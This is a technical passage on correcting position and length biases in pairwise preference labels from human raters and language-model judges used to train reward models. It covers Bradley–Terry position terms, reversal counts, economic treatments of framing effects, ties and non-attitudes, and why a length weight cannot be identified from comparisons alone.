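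During training, the position term makes a win count for more when it comes from the unfavourable slot. In the earlier pair, with a score gap of 0.4 and b = 0.6, the model expects i to win 73% of the time when it is first, so a win pushes the gap up by 0.27. When i is second, the model expects it to win 45% of the time, so a win pushes the gap up by 0.55, about twice as much. Each first-slot win also pushes b up, and each second-slot win pushes it down, until the predicted number of first-slot wins matches the observed number.

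After training, the team discards b and scores responses with r alone. The term b accounted for the conditions under which people or judges labeled the pairs, and a response that the reward model scores later has no slot.

This only works if the display order doesn't depend on the content of the responses. Suppose one model's responses are always shown first when compared with another's, and the network can recognize the first model's style. The network can then add a bonus for that style while b falls by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged. Discarding b then leaves the bonus in the reward. This is the same problem as with the new and old models, with writing style in place of the group.

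If that model came first in 80% of comparisons, the other 20% would help to separate the effect of its style from the effect of its slot. But this would depend on b being constant. If b were larger in comparisons involving that style than in others, a single estimate of b would be too small for those comparisons, and part of the difference would end up in the style's score. If the order were random, the style would be in each slot equally often, so the error wouldn't favour it on average.

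### Estimates for language-model judges

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data with ten items and four judges. Most of the judges' position effects were between 0.3 and 1.2 in size, and one item of each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 comparisons, the typical error in b was 0.039. Methods that ignored order effectively set b to zero and had a typical error of 0.68.

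They then collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 language-model judges. Every judge compared responses in both orders on three benchmarks with human preference labels: MT-Bench, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The estimated b differed between judges in size and sign, and broadly matched how often each judge's verdict changed after the responses were swapped.

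To test an unbalanced design, the researchers took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons, so one model in each pair came first almost every time. A plain Bradley–Terry model that pooled all the judges became much worse at predicting held-out human preferences, but the models with a position term for each judge remained stable. They also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time regardless of content.

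Removing a judge's position effect reveals its preferences, which may still differ from people's. For Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English, the researchers tested whether the judges' consensus across all prompts could stand in for human preferences. With the full set of human labels for these prompts, the test rejected that consensus in every usable split of the data. It never rejected a consensus fitted only to the non-English prompts.

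*BayesJudge* estimates position effects with a model that allows ties. In one order, the model gives the outcomes "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" the strengths θ + β, τ and −θ − β. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of β but not of θ. The log-odds of A over B are therefore 2θ + 2β in the first order and 2θ − 2β in the other, so the score gap is 2θ and b is 2β. The tie strength τ cancels, so a pair's tendency to produce ties doesn't affect these log-odds.

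The reversal counts for the three judges on SummEval allow an independent check, because the ratio e^(2b) also holds in this model. A negative b means a bias toward the second slot.

| Judge | First-slot reversals | Second-slot reversals | b from the reversal ratio | b from the *BayesJudge* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
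| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

The two methods agree closely for GPT-4o-mini and reasonably well for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio depends on a single first-slot reversal. With two such reversals the estimate would have been −2.99, and with none it would have been infinite, so we can't tell from these counts exactly how strong its preference for the second slot is.

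The same difficulty appears in a simulation where the researchers knew the true values. They report that the model recovered these values accurately, and its estimate for an unbiased judge was close to zero, but it estimated 2.8 for a judge with a true b of 4. A b of 4 implies about 3,000 first-slot reversals for every second-slot reversal, and a b of 2.8 implies about 270. The reversals among 800 training comparisons provide little basis for distinguishing these two values.

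Including the position term also improved predictions of held-out labels. On SummEval, the full model assigned about 14% more probability to the human and model labels for a typical pair of summaries than a version with β fixed at zero did.

### Testing whether b is constant

Repeating identical calls tests whether position pushes every pair in the same direction. Suppose the second slot helps in every pair, so that i's chance of winning is lower when it comes first (p₁) than when it comes second (p₂). A first-slot reversal then has probability p₁(1 − p₂), which is less than both p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). Two identical calls disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) when i comes first and 2p₂(1 − p₂) when it comes second, so first-slot reversals can't be more than half as common as these disagreements.

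The rates of first-slot reversals in Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries exceed this limit. With the article last, the limit for GPT-4o-mini is 0.8% of swap pairs, half of its 1.6% disagreement between identical calls, but the observed rate was 10.2%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the limit is about 2% and the observed rate was 7.2%. The small number of repeats cannot explain an excess as large as GPT-4o-mini's. Position must have helped the first summary in some pairs and the second summary in others.

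For such a judge, the b calculated from reversals describes an average tendency. It is still useful for comparing tasks and prompts, and the differences are large. The reversals in the same study imply a b of about 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first and −0.6 with the article last. In Brocai and Becker's experiments, the b of GPT-5.4-mini was about 1.7 for reading passages and −1.7 for student essays. Pooling equal numbers of reversals from those two tasks would give a b of zero, which would not correct the position effect in either task.

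A team can instead fit a separate b for each judge, task and prompt layout, if it has enough labels in every category. When the responses are evenly matched, the standard error of b is 0.20 with 100 labels and 0.06 with 1,000. The error is larger when many pairs have a clear winner.

Human raters often contribute too few labels for a reliable individual estimate, so it makes sense to pull each rater's b towards the group average. A Bayesian model does this with a prior, which also keeps estimates finite when an item has won all its comparisons. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) describes software for fitting Bayesian versions of the Bradley–Terry model and its extensions, including those for order effects.

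The position effect may also depend on how good the two responses are, as with the hurried rater who takes the first acceptable answer. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, studied a similar question in chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first. In the notation used here, his model replaces b with

b₀ + b₁ × (r_i + r_j)/2,

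so the advantage can grow or shrink with the average strength of the players. Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Leaving out draws, White won an estimated 54.5% of games between two average players and 55.4% between two equally strong players well above the average.

This difference is small, and the 95% interval for the change with strength begins at zero. Glickman also found that the full model fitted better than one with a constant advantage for White. But on the same measure, the constant-advantage model fitted worse than a model with no advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage he estimated. The comparison of fit is therefore weak evidence that the advantage depends on strength.

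Glickman's formula is also hard to apply to preference labels because it uses the average of the two scores, (r_i + r_j)/2, which has no fixed meaning across prompts. Chess players face opponents of many strengths, which puts all of them on one scale. Responses to different prompts are never compared with each other, so their scores have no common zero point. To find out whether b is larger when both responses are good, a team would need separate ratings, such as the five-point helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2.

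A constant b can still be a useful approximation when the true effect varies. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose position effect differed randomly between pairs of items, but still fitted one b per judge. As the standard deviation of these differences rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in a judge's average b grew from 0.039 to 0.114. The rank correlation between the estimated and true human rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 obtained from the 800 human labels alone. The simulated differences were unrelated to the quality of the items. Effects that depend on quality, as in Glickman's model, could cause larger errors.

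Balancing the order prevents some of this damage. In a single pair, the response with the higher score also has the higher win rate averaged over the two orders, whatever b is. A b that varies between pairs can still change a ranking built from many pairs, because it shrinks some win-rate gaps more than others.

### A separate order effect for each item

Some responses may benefit more than others from coming first. A response with a strong opening might impress a rater who hasn't yet read the alternative, while a careful correction might work better after the mistake it corrects. Butler and Whelan describe a model of a comparable effect in sports, in which each team has one strength at home and another away. They note that a single home advantage shared by all teams often fits the data, although this may be because there are too few games to show that teams differ.

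In this model, each response has a score h_i for the first slot and a score v_i for the second. The log-odds of choosing i are h_i − v_j when i comes first and v_i − h_j when it comes second. To recover the earlier notation, let r_i be the midpoint of the two scores and b_i half their difference. The log-odds then become

r_i − r_j + (b_i + b_j) when i comes first
r_i − r_j − (b_i + b_j) when i comes second.

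A swap pair still recovers r_i − r_j, because averaging the log-odds removes b_i + b_j just as it removed b. But the pair gives only the sum of the two order effects, so finding out which response benefits more from being first requires more comparisons.

When each model has a separate score for each slot, comparisons in a single order lose most of their value. In the triangle of X, Y and Z, X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X, so each of the six scores appears in only one comparison. The preference model can therefore fit any three win rates perfectly, and the fit doesn't show how the three models rank.

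A reward model could learn these effects if its network produced a second output, b_i, for each response. The position term in the loss would then be s·(b_i + b_j) instead of s·b. With a random display order, the network could learn which kinds of text benefit from coming first. The team would still discard the position term after training. However, the network would have to learn two functions from the same labels, and the second could be hard to estimate if the effects are small.

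The meaning of an order-free preference also becomes less clear. Suppose response i has a score of 1.0 in the first slot and −0.6 in the second, while response j has 0.3 and 0.1. Both have a midpoint of 0.2. Against an average response with a score of zero in either slot, i wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, while j wins 57% and 52% of the time. So i ranks above j if both are always shown first, but below j if both are always shown second. They are equal at the midpoint only because it gives the two slots the same weight.

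## What to conclude when the winner changes with the order

Suppose a rater picks the first response in both orders, giving the team one vote for i and one for j. When preparing the training data, the team can call the pair a tie, drop it, average the two verdicts, or keep both and fit a model with a position term. The right choice depends on why the winner changed, which the team can't tell from the two votes alone.

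### Ties, averages and missing pairs

Averaging gives each response half a win. In the reward-model loss, the pair then contributes

−½ log σ(r_i − r_j) − ½ log σ(r_j − r_i),

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. Recording a tie as half a win for each response has exactly the same effect on training. The difference is in what the record claims. An average is one observation to combine with others, while a tie asserts that these two responses are equally good.

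That assertion can be wrong when the position effect outweighs a real preference. If a judge has a score gap of 1 in favor of i and a b of 2, it would choose i 73% of the time without the position effect. With the effect, 71% of swap pairs are reversals, so most records in the file would list i and j as equally good.

Dropping reversed pairs avoids making claims about them, but it leaves mostly easy comparisons. With b = 0.6, a pair with a score gap of 0.4 keeps the same winner after a swap 48% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 3 does so 89% of the time. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, the close pairs make up only 35% of what remains. The loss can be much worse with a strongly biased judge. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, dropping reversals from Gemma-3-4B's verdicts on reading passages would keep 46% of the pairs with the widest quality gap and 9% of those with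 the narrowest.

Dropping also exaggerates the preferences in the pairs that remain. If the two verdicts are independent, the ratio of double wins for i to double wins for j is

e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ),

where Δ is the score gap. The position term cancels, but the gap doubles. For a gap of 0.4, i wins 69% of the surviving pairs, compared with 60% for a rater with no position effect. A reward model trained on those pairs would still rank i above j, but it would learn a preference twice as strong as the real one.

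Fitting a position term keeps every verdict and corrects the gap, provided the estimated b is right for the pair in question.

### One pair judged by many people

These rules can give different answers even with unlimited data. Suppose a large group of raters judges one pair, and each rater sees it in one random order. With a score gap of 0.4 and a b of 0.6, 73.1% of the raters who see i first choose it, compared with 45.0% of those who see it second.

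Averaging the two rates gives 59.1%. Removing b gives σ(0.4) = 59.9%. A third approach is to count only the people who would make the same choice in both orders, as the economists Goldin and Reck do in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018).

Nobody in this example saw both orders, so the team can't pick those people out individually. It can still work out how many there are under an assumption that Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity, which requires the frame to push everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, that means nobody would choose i in the second slot but reject it in the first. Everyone who chose i when it was second would then also have chosen it first, so 45.0% of raters choose i in either order. Everyone who rejected i when it was first would also have rejected it second, so 26.9% choose j in either order. Among these consistent choosers, i's share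 is

45.0 / (45.0 + 26.9) = 62.6%.

The other 28.1% choose whichever response comes first, so their choices don't show what they prefer. If all of them prefer j, 45.0% of the whole group prefers i; if all of them prefer i, 73.1% does. Under monotonicity, the data can't narrow this range further.

Each method therefore amounts to a guess about the people who follow the slot.

| Method | Share of everyone who prefers i | Share assumed among the 28.1% who follow the slot |
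|---|---|---|
| Average the two rates | 59.1% | 50% |
| Remove b | 59.9% | 53% |
| Extend the consistent choosers' share to everyone | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Assume nothing about those who follow the slot | 45.0% to 73.1% | 0% to 100% |

The 53% comes from treating the position-term model as a description of a population in which some people prefer i and others prefer j, each to varying degrees. Placing an item first shifts everyone toward it by the same amount, which changes the choices of people whose preference is weaker than the shift. These people are close to evenly divided between i and j because their preferences are weak.

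The 62.6% would hold for all raters if the habit of choosing by position were unrelated to preferences, as it might be for raters who are tired or paid by the task. Goldin and Reck describe models in which the two are related and models in which they are not. They expect that in many applications the people swayed by a frame, such as the order of the options, will have different preferences from the rest.

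For this pair, the single-number estimates differ by less than four points, and all put i ahead. The difference matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum that needs a supermajority and whose wording affects some voters. Randomizing the wording pulls the result towards 50%, so those voters could cause the proposal to fail. With a 60% threshold, i would fail if we used the average but pass if we counted only the consistent choosers.

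### When some people favour the other slot

Monotonicity is a strong assumption, and it can fail in a group of hurried raters, who take the first response that is good enough, or the last one if neither is. Suppose they all agree that i is better than j, but they have different standards:

- 55.0% find both responses good enough and take the first.
- 18.1% find only i good enough and choose it in either order.
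- 26.9% find neither good enough and take the second.

When i is first, the first two groups choose it, which gives 73.1%. When i is second, the last two groups choose it, which gives 45.0%. These choice rates are the same as before, but now everyone prefers i, so both the 62.6% and the upper bound of 73.1% are far too low.

Without monotonicity, the share of the population that prefers i could be anywhere from 18.1% to 100%. The lower limit applies if the 55.0% and the 26.9% all prefer j. The 62.6% is still a minimum for the share of consistent choosers who prefer i, because people who follow the second slot make that group look more evenly divided than it is.

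Goldin and Reck point out that a majority can choose one option under every frame even when most people prefer the other. Suppose 60% choose response i when it is first and 55% choose it when it is second. This could happen if 45% always take the first response, 40% always take the second, and only 15% choose i for its content. If everyone who chooses by slot prefers the other response, j, then i wins in both orders even though only 15% of the group prefer it.

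Such an extreme case is unlikely. If the same people judge both orders, a team can check for it by comparing how often they change their choice when the order is swapped with how often they change it when the same pair is repeated in the same order.

### Counting only the choices that survive a swap

Economists have studied this problem because governments and companies often have to infer what people want from choices that depend on presentation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) take the strictest approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. One case they mention is people whose choices reverse when the options are listed in a different order.

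When i and j are compared in both orders, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks i above j only if i wins both times. If the winner changes with the order, the criterion leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity instead of choosing between the conflicting verdicts.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it a tie. Suppose the winner between responses i and j changes with the order, and someone then corrects a small mistake in i. The corrected version beats the original in both orders, but the winner between it and j may still change with the order. If such a change meant that two responses were equally good, j would be exactly as good as both versions of i, even though the corrected version is better. A team that records every such pair as a tie can therefore introduce contradictions into its data.

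The strict rule can leave very little to learn from. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the news-summary study by Zarei and colleagues, it would leave more than half the pairs unranked when the article came first. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion can become very coarse when choices conflict severely.

Their main remedy is to use evidence other than the choices themselves to identify and exclude choices that people made without properly understanding the options. In their example, someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and the room turns out to have been dark. A preference project could use its interface logs for this. If a rater never scrolled down to the second response, the team could discard that verdict and keep the one from the other order, in which the rater read both. The pair would then have a usable label even though its winner changed.

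Bernheim and Rangel are more sceptical of following whichever choice a person makes most often. Analysts can invent endless variations of the circumstances, so the most frequent choice may depend on which ones they include. A rare circumstance may also be the one in which people decide best. The first objection is weaker for display order, since a pair has only two orders and a team can weight them equally, but it applies more strongly when the prompt also varies. Because DeepSeek-V3.1's favoured slot changed with the layout, its average verdict could depend on how many prompts of each layout the team used.

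### Do the other raters resemble the consistent ones?

Goldin and Reck object that Bernheim and Rangel's approach provides no information about the people whose choices depend on the frame. It is also hard to apply when each person makes only one choice, as in most preference datasets. Cheung and Masatlioglu describe the same difficulty in marketing, where total sales can show that a promotion worked but not which customers it influenced.

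Goldin and Reck suggest two ways to learn more about the people who follow the frame. The first is to compare people with similar characteristics. Suppose half of the raters are experienced and choose i 60.0% of the time when it is first and 50.0% when it is second. The other half are new and choose it 86.2% and 40.0% of the time. The overall rates are still 73.1% and 45.0%, but i's share among consistent choosers is 55.6% for experienced raters and 74.3% for new ones.

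If the slot-followers in each half prefer i at the same rate as the consistent choosers in that half, 65.0% of all raters prefer i. This is higher than 62.6% because most slot-followers are new raters, and consistent new raters prefer i more often than consistent experienced raters do. The calculation would still be wrong if, among equally experienced raters, those with weaker preferences were more likely to follow the slot.

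The other way is to change how easily order sways people without changing what they prefer, for example by giving a random half of the raters more time. Suppose i then wins 68.1% of the time when first and 50.0% when second. The share who consistently choose i has risen from 45.0% to 50.0%, and the share who consistently choose j from 26.9% to 31.9%. The extra time made another 10% of raters consistent, split evenly between i and j. That would be a reason to think the remaining slot-followers are also evenly divided, which favours the average over the 62.6%.

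In Goldin and Reck's application, some employees had to opt in to a pension plan and others had to opt out. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. Goldin and Reck also found that employees' preferences were strongly related to their sensitivity to the default, so the consistent employees were not a representative sample of all employees.

All these estimates assume that a choice reveals a preference if it stays the same across frames. Swapping the order can't test that assumption, because a rater who always picks the more confident answer without checking it will do so in both orders and look consistent.

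### Indifference, noise or no preference

Individual reversals raise a further question, because a rater who follows the slot may not have a preference to recover.

When the winner changes with the order, the judge may be indifferent between the two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes described in text, answering only "A" or "B". GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 in both orders, and $10,000 over the car in both orders. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" both times, so its choice changed with the order. The researchers concluded that models learn to express indifference by always giving the same letter.

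Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model that answers "A" in both orders is indifferent between the two options. They fitted a preference model to each language model's choices, with and without averaging over the two orders. Answering "A" both times selects each option once, so averaging records a 50–50 preference. The preference models fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better across a wide range of language models, which the researchers consider strong evidence for indifference.

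The result shows that these answers shouldn't count as preferences for whichever outcome came first. It is weaker evidence that the system is indifferent, because a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same improvement. Averaging over both orders cancels most of that bias whether the system is exactly indifferent or has a mild preference that the bias overrides.

A better test is to vary the amount of money in the car example. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should choose a somewhat larger amount, such as $3,500, in both orders. If it instead answered "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $6,000, exact indifference could not explain the result, since $6,000 is clearly better than $2,000. The model would have either no settled preference across a wide range of amounts or a real preference too weak to overcome its tendency to answer "A".

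A team can apply the same test to responses by making a small, clear improvement to one of them and repeating the swap. It can also leave out the reversed pairs, fit scores to the remaining comparisons, and use those scores to estimate the gap between the responses in each omitted pair. If the reversals come from indifference, the gaps should be near zero, while a strong position effect could also reverse pairs with larger gaps. This check requires responses that appear in several comparisons.

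Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew larger, but Claude-Sonnet-5 still frequently reversed its choice when the order changed in Yazan's experiment. Indifference is a plausible explanation there because the questions had no right answer, but it is less plausible when one of two responses contains a serious error.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check, because repeating comparisons in the same order will reveal it. It accounted for almost none of GPT-4o-mini's reversals on news summaries, but it may account for many human reversals, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their minds within three days. Collecting more labels helps with noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that always picks the first response.

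The remaining possibility is that the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that non-attitudes are common in human feedback and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels.

The team examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences people had constructed on the spot, for instance by focusing on a different aspect each time.

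These percentages describe 44 cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude, but a careless click could produce the same inconsistency.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The researchers also measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, relative to that person's ratings overall. Removing the people with high variation changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

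The less variable half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter changed the result in a consistent direction. But the variability measure compares ratings of different prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will also have more variable ratings. People who rate nearly everything in a topic very high will have less variable ones. The filter may remove some discerning raters along with the unreliable ones.

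In these experiments, people rated repeated and reworded items one at a time. Ghafouri and colleagues do define order consistency for pairs, as the share of a rater's choices that stay the same when the order is swapped. They suggest that a low value indicates anchoring or minimal effort. Their data support the broader claim that people often give unstable answers, but don't show how many reversals in pairwise data come from people without a preference.

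How a team should handle a reversed pair depends on why the rater's choice changed. If the rater is indifferent, a 50–50 label correctly trains the reward model to score the two responses equally. If the rater has formed no preference, the same label trains the model on a judgment of equality that nobody made. It then makes more sense to exclude the pair or give it less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for non-attitudes.

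### What a forced choice hides

A screen with only two buttons makes these cases harder to tell apart. Suppose 60% of raters choose i. Perhaps 60% prefer i and 40% prefer j. Or perhaps 20% prefer i, nobody prefers j, and the remaining 80% have no preference and pick at random. Half of that 80% land on i, which again gives

20% + ½ × 80% = 60%.

The labels are identical, but choosing i would disappoint 40% of people in the first case and nobody in the second.

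*BayesJudge* proves in general that the share of raters who would call a tie can't be estimated from data that record only which response wins when ties are excluded. Let u be that share, and let q be the share who prefer i among raters who have a preference. Then (1 − u)q of all raters prefer i and (1 − u)(1 − q) prefer j. The ratio is q to 1 − q for every u below 100%, so every such u fits the data equally well. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of q more precise but gives no information about u.

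The researchers also simulated 1,000 comparisons and randomly changed each tie into a win for one response. Their model underestimated the probability of a tie by about 10 percentage points, and more data didn't correct the error. When the simulated raters could report ties, the bias disappeared.

Showing a pair in both orders doesn't always show whether a rater has a preference. An indifferent rater may always choose the first response. Another rater may slightly prefer response i but still choose whichever response comes first, because position affects the choice more than the preference does. Both raters choose the first response twice, so their records are the same.

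An "equal" button lets the indifferent rater report a tie and gives the team a third count from which to estimate u. But one rater may press it for any small difference and another only for near-identical responses. Raters with no opinion may also press it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A separate "can't judge" button would help distinguish raters with no opinion from those who find the responses equally good.

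A team can also use the tie button to test whether reversals express indifference. It can collect swap pairs from two random groups of raters and offer the button to only one group. If reversals express indifference, many of them should become ties in both orders when raters have the button. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not show this pattern in the news-summary study, where it almost never chose "Equal". Either its reversals don't express indifference, or it doesn't use the tie option to express it.

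## Length, which swapping positions does not remove

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for longer responses, because the longer response is still longer after the swap. A swap test doesn't reveal this preference either, since a judge that always picks the longer response will pick the same one in both orders.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on rankings in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, using sets of 30 short overviews of the Moon. Each overview contained six statements, each of which could be true or false, and about half of the overviews also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no facts. Five of the 15 judges could tell good answers from bad ones but clearly favoured the elaborated versions. On average, rankings based on these judges' verdicts placed 61% of the five fully correct overviews in the top five. Taking a majority vote over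 both orders left the figure at 61%, while adjusting for length raised it to 85%.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

The extra text in that test was designed to add nothing useful. In ordinary use, a longer answer may win because it includes a step or a warning that the shorter one omits. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a way to remove the effect of length from reward models but concede that people may really prefer longer answers in some cases. Users sometimes ask for detail, and readers tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one.

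Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to split the preference for longer answers into parts. They assume that a response's quality depends on its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, tone and other traits that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by entropy, and it usually grows with length.

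To test this, they had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals, so an unchanged answer would win 50% of the time. Repeating an answer to triple its length added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. When the researchers asked for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70%.

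GPT-4's preferences therefore depended on more than word count. But entropy doesn't measure whether the added information was useful, and asking for detail may also change how accurate or well organized an answer is.

A judge can also favour an answer that only sounds more informative. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same facts, it chose the version with authoritative-sounding clauses every time, but it penalized obvious filler. A test that pads answers only with obvious filler could therefore show no length bias in a judge that favours empty elaboration.

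### How often people and judges choose the longer response

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and language-model judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Human annotators picked a winner or a tie for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges did the same for the same pairs in both display orders, and the researchers averaged the results from the two orders.

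Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more than people did. The gap was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two judges, both small models, favoured longer responses about 2 points less than people did. On overall quality, judges and people agreed almost exactly when the two lengths differed by less than 25%. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

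The gap also varied by language. In Norwegian, people chose the longer response 52.7% of the time and judges 61.6%. In Hindi, people chose it 77.0% of the time and judges slightly less, at 74.2%. A correction that reduced every judge's preference for length by the same amount would bring the Norwegian verdicts closer to people's and push the Hindi verdicts further away. The annotators and some of the tasks also differed between languages, so language itself may not be the reason.

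The annotators called ties much more often than the judges did, which may explain part of the overall gap. The published shares are adjusted for ties, so frequent ties pull them towards 50%. On safety, 94.6% of the human labels were ties, and the longer response's share was 51.0% for humans and 57.2% for the judges. On overall quality, where ties were less common, its share was 67.8% for humans and 71.0% for the judges. If each tie counts as half a win, people chose the longer response in about 70% of the pairs where they named a winner, which is close to the judges' figure.

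The evidence is clearer in the pairs that annotators called a tie but a judge did not. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of them, so either length or something that usually comes with it was breaking the tie.

Mikhailov and colleagues can't tell whether a judge favors a longer response for its length or for a useful detail that the annotator missed, because length and content vary together in their data. Length may also have swayed the annotators behind the human figure, and only one annotator labeled each pair. Rewriting responses to similar lengths, as Zarei and colleagues did with news summaries, doesn't fully solve the problem because it also changes the content.

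### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from length

An analyst might hope to estimate the length weight k in the same way as the position term b. With response i in the first slot, the log-odds that it wins are

(q_i − q_j) + k·(ℓ_i − ℓ_j) + b,

where q is again quality apart from length and ℓ is length.

Suppose i is elaborate, with ℓ = 1, and j is plain, with ℓ = 0. The table shows three possible explanations of a judge's choices.

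| Explanation | q_i | q_j | k | b | i wins when first | i wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i is better and length has no effect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 73% | 45% |
| i is worse but gains from its length | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 73% | 45% |
| i is better and neither length nor position has an effect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

If the observed rates are 73% and 45%, swapping the responses rules out the third explanation. It can't distinguish between the first two, which predict the same verdicts even though a different response is better under each.

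More responses don't help. Add any number δ, multiplied by each response's length, to that response's quality, and subtract δ from k. Then for every pair

(q_i + δℓ_i) − (q_j + δℓ_j) + (k − δ)(ℓ_i − ℓ_j) = (q_i − q_j) + k·(ℓ_i − ℓ_j).

Xu and colleagues prove that this means quality and the length weight cannot be separated when each response has its own free score and a fixed length. The position term does not have this problem because the same response can appear in either slot. They acknowledge that the mathematics is old and would not surprise a specialist in psychological measurement, but they object that people who correct language-model judges report the length weight as if the data determined it.

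They also checked the result on real verdicts. For 48 sets of comparisons, they moved k by up to 1 in either direction from its estimated value and refitted the qualities each time. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra data provided no information about k.

A Bayesian model will still return a value for k, because the prior determines one. Suppose the data fix the total score gap in the example at 0.4. With the priors that Xu and colleagues normally use, the model attributes 0.33 of the gap to length and 0.07 to quality. With a prior on k that is ten times tighter, the same data give 0.13 for length and 0.27 for quality. Both sets of priors make quality independent of length, so the model counts much of what goes along with length as bias.

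That assumption was true of the Moon overviews, and the correction worked well. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it raised the share of the best overviews found from 50% to 82%. The strongest judges, including GPT-5.1, found all of them without a correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plain versions, the correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

On SummEval, by contrast, human raters tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries identified, from 52% to 43%. It also did some harm on Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4. In simulations, the correction began to hurt once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. An analyst who has only comparisons can't measure that correlation.

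The same difficulty arises with a reward model, even though it calculates every score from the text. Its network can compute a response's length, so it can add any multiple of that length to the score.

### Trusted labels and paired renderings

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

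They tried this 6,000 times for each number of trusted labels, using five judges and 60 sets of responses. With 40 labels, the correction passed the test in 59% of cases where length was irrelevant to quality, and in none where length was a real sign of quality. Using the resulting rankings, they found 76% of the best responses in the first group, compared with 85% when the correction was always applied. With five labels, the correction wrongly passed twice. This never happened with ten or more, but with 60 sets of responses, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

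The test is reliable only if the trusted labels are. If the labels come from a stronger judge that also rewards padding, the test will make a needed correction look harmful. Human labels have the same weakness if raters skim long answers and assume they are thorough.

The other remedy is a paired rendering, which presents the same content at two lengths. Both versions have the same quality score, so quality cancels when a judge compares them. If the difference in length is set to 1, the log-odds that the longer version wins are k + b when it comes first and k − b when it comes second.

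Suppose the longer version wins 83% of the time when it is first and 60% when it is second. The log-odds are 1.6 and 0.4. Half their sum gives k = 1.0, and half their difference gives b = 0.6. If this k also applies to the two responses in the table above, the second explanation is correct. Response i leads by 0.4 in total, but its length contributes 1.0, so its quality is 0.6 lower than j's. With 500 verdicts in each order, k would have a standard error of about 0.08.

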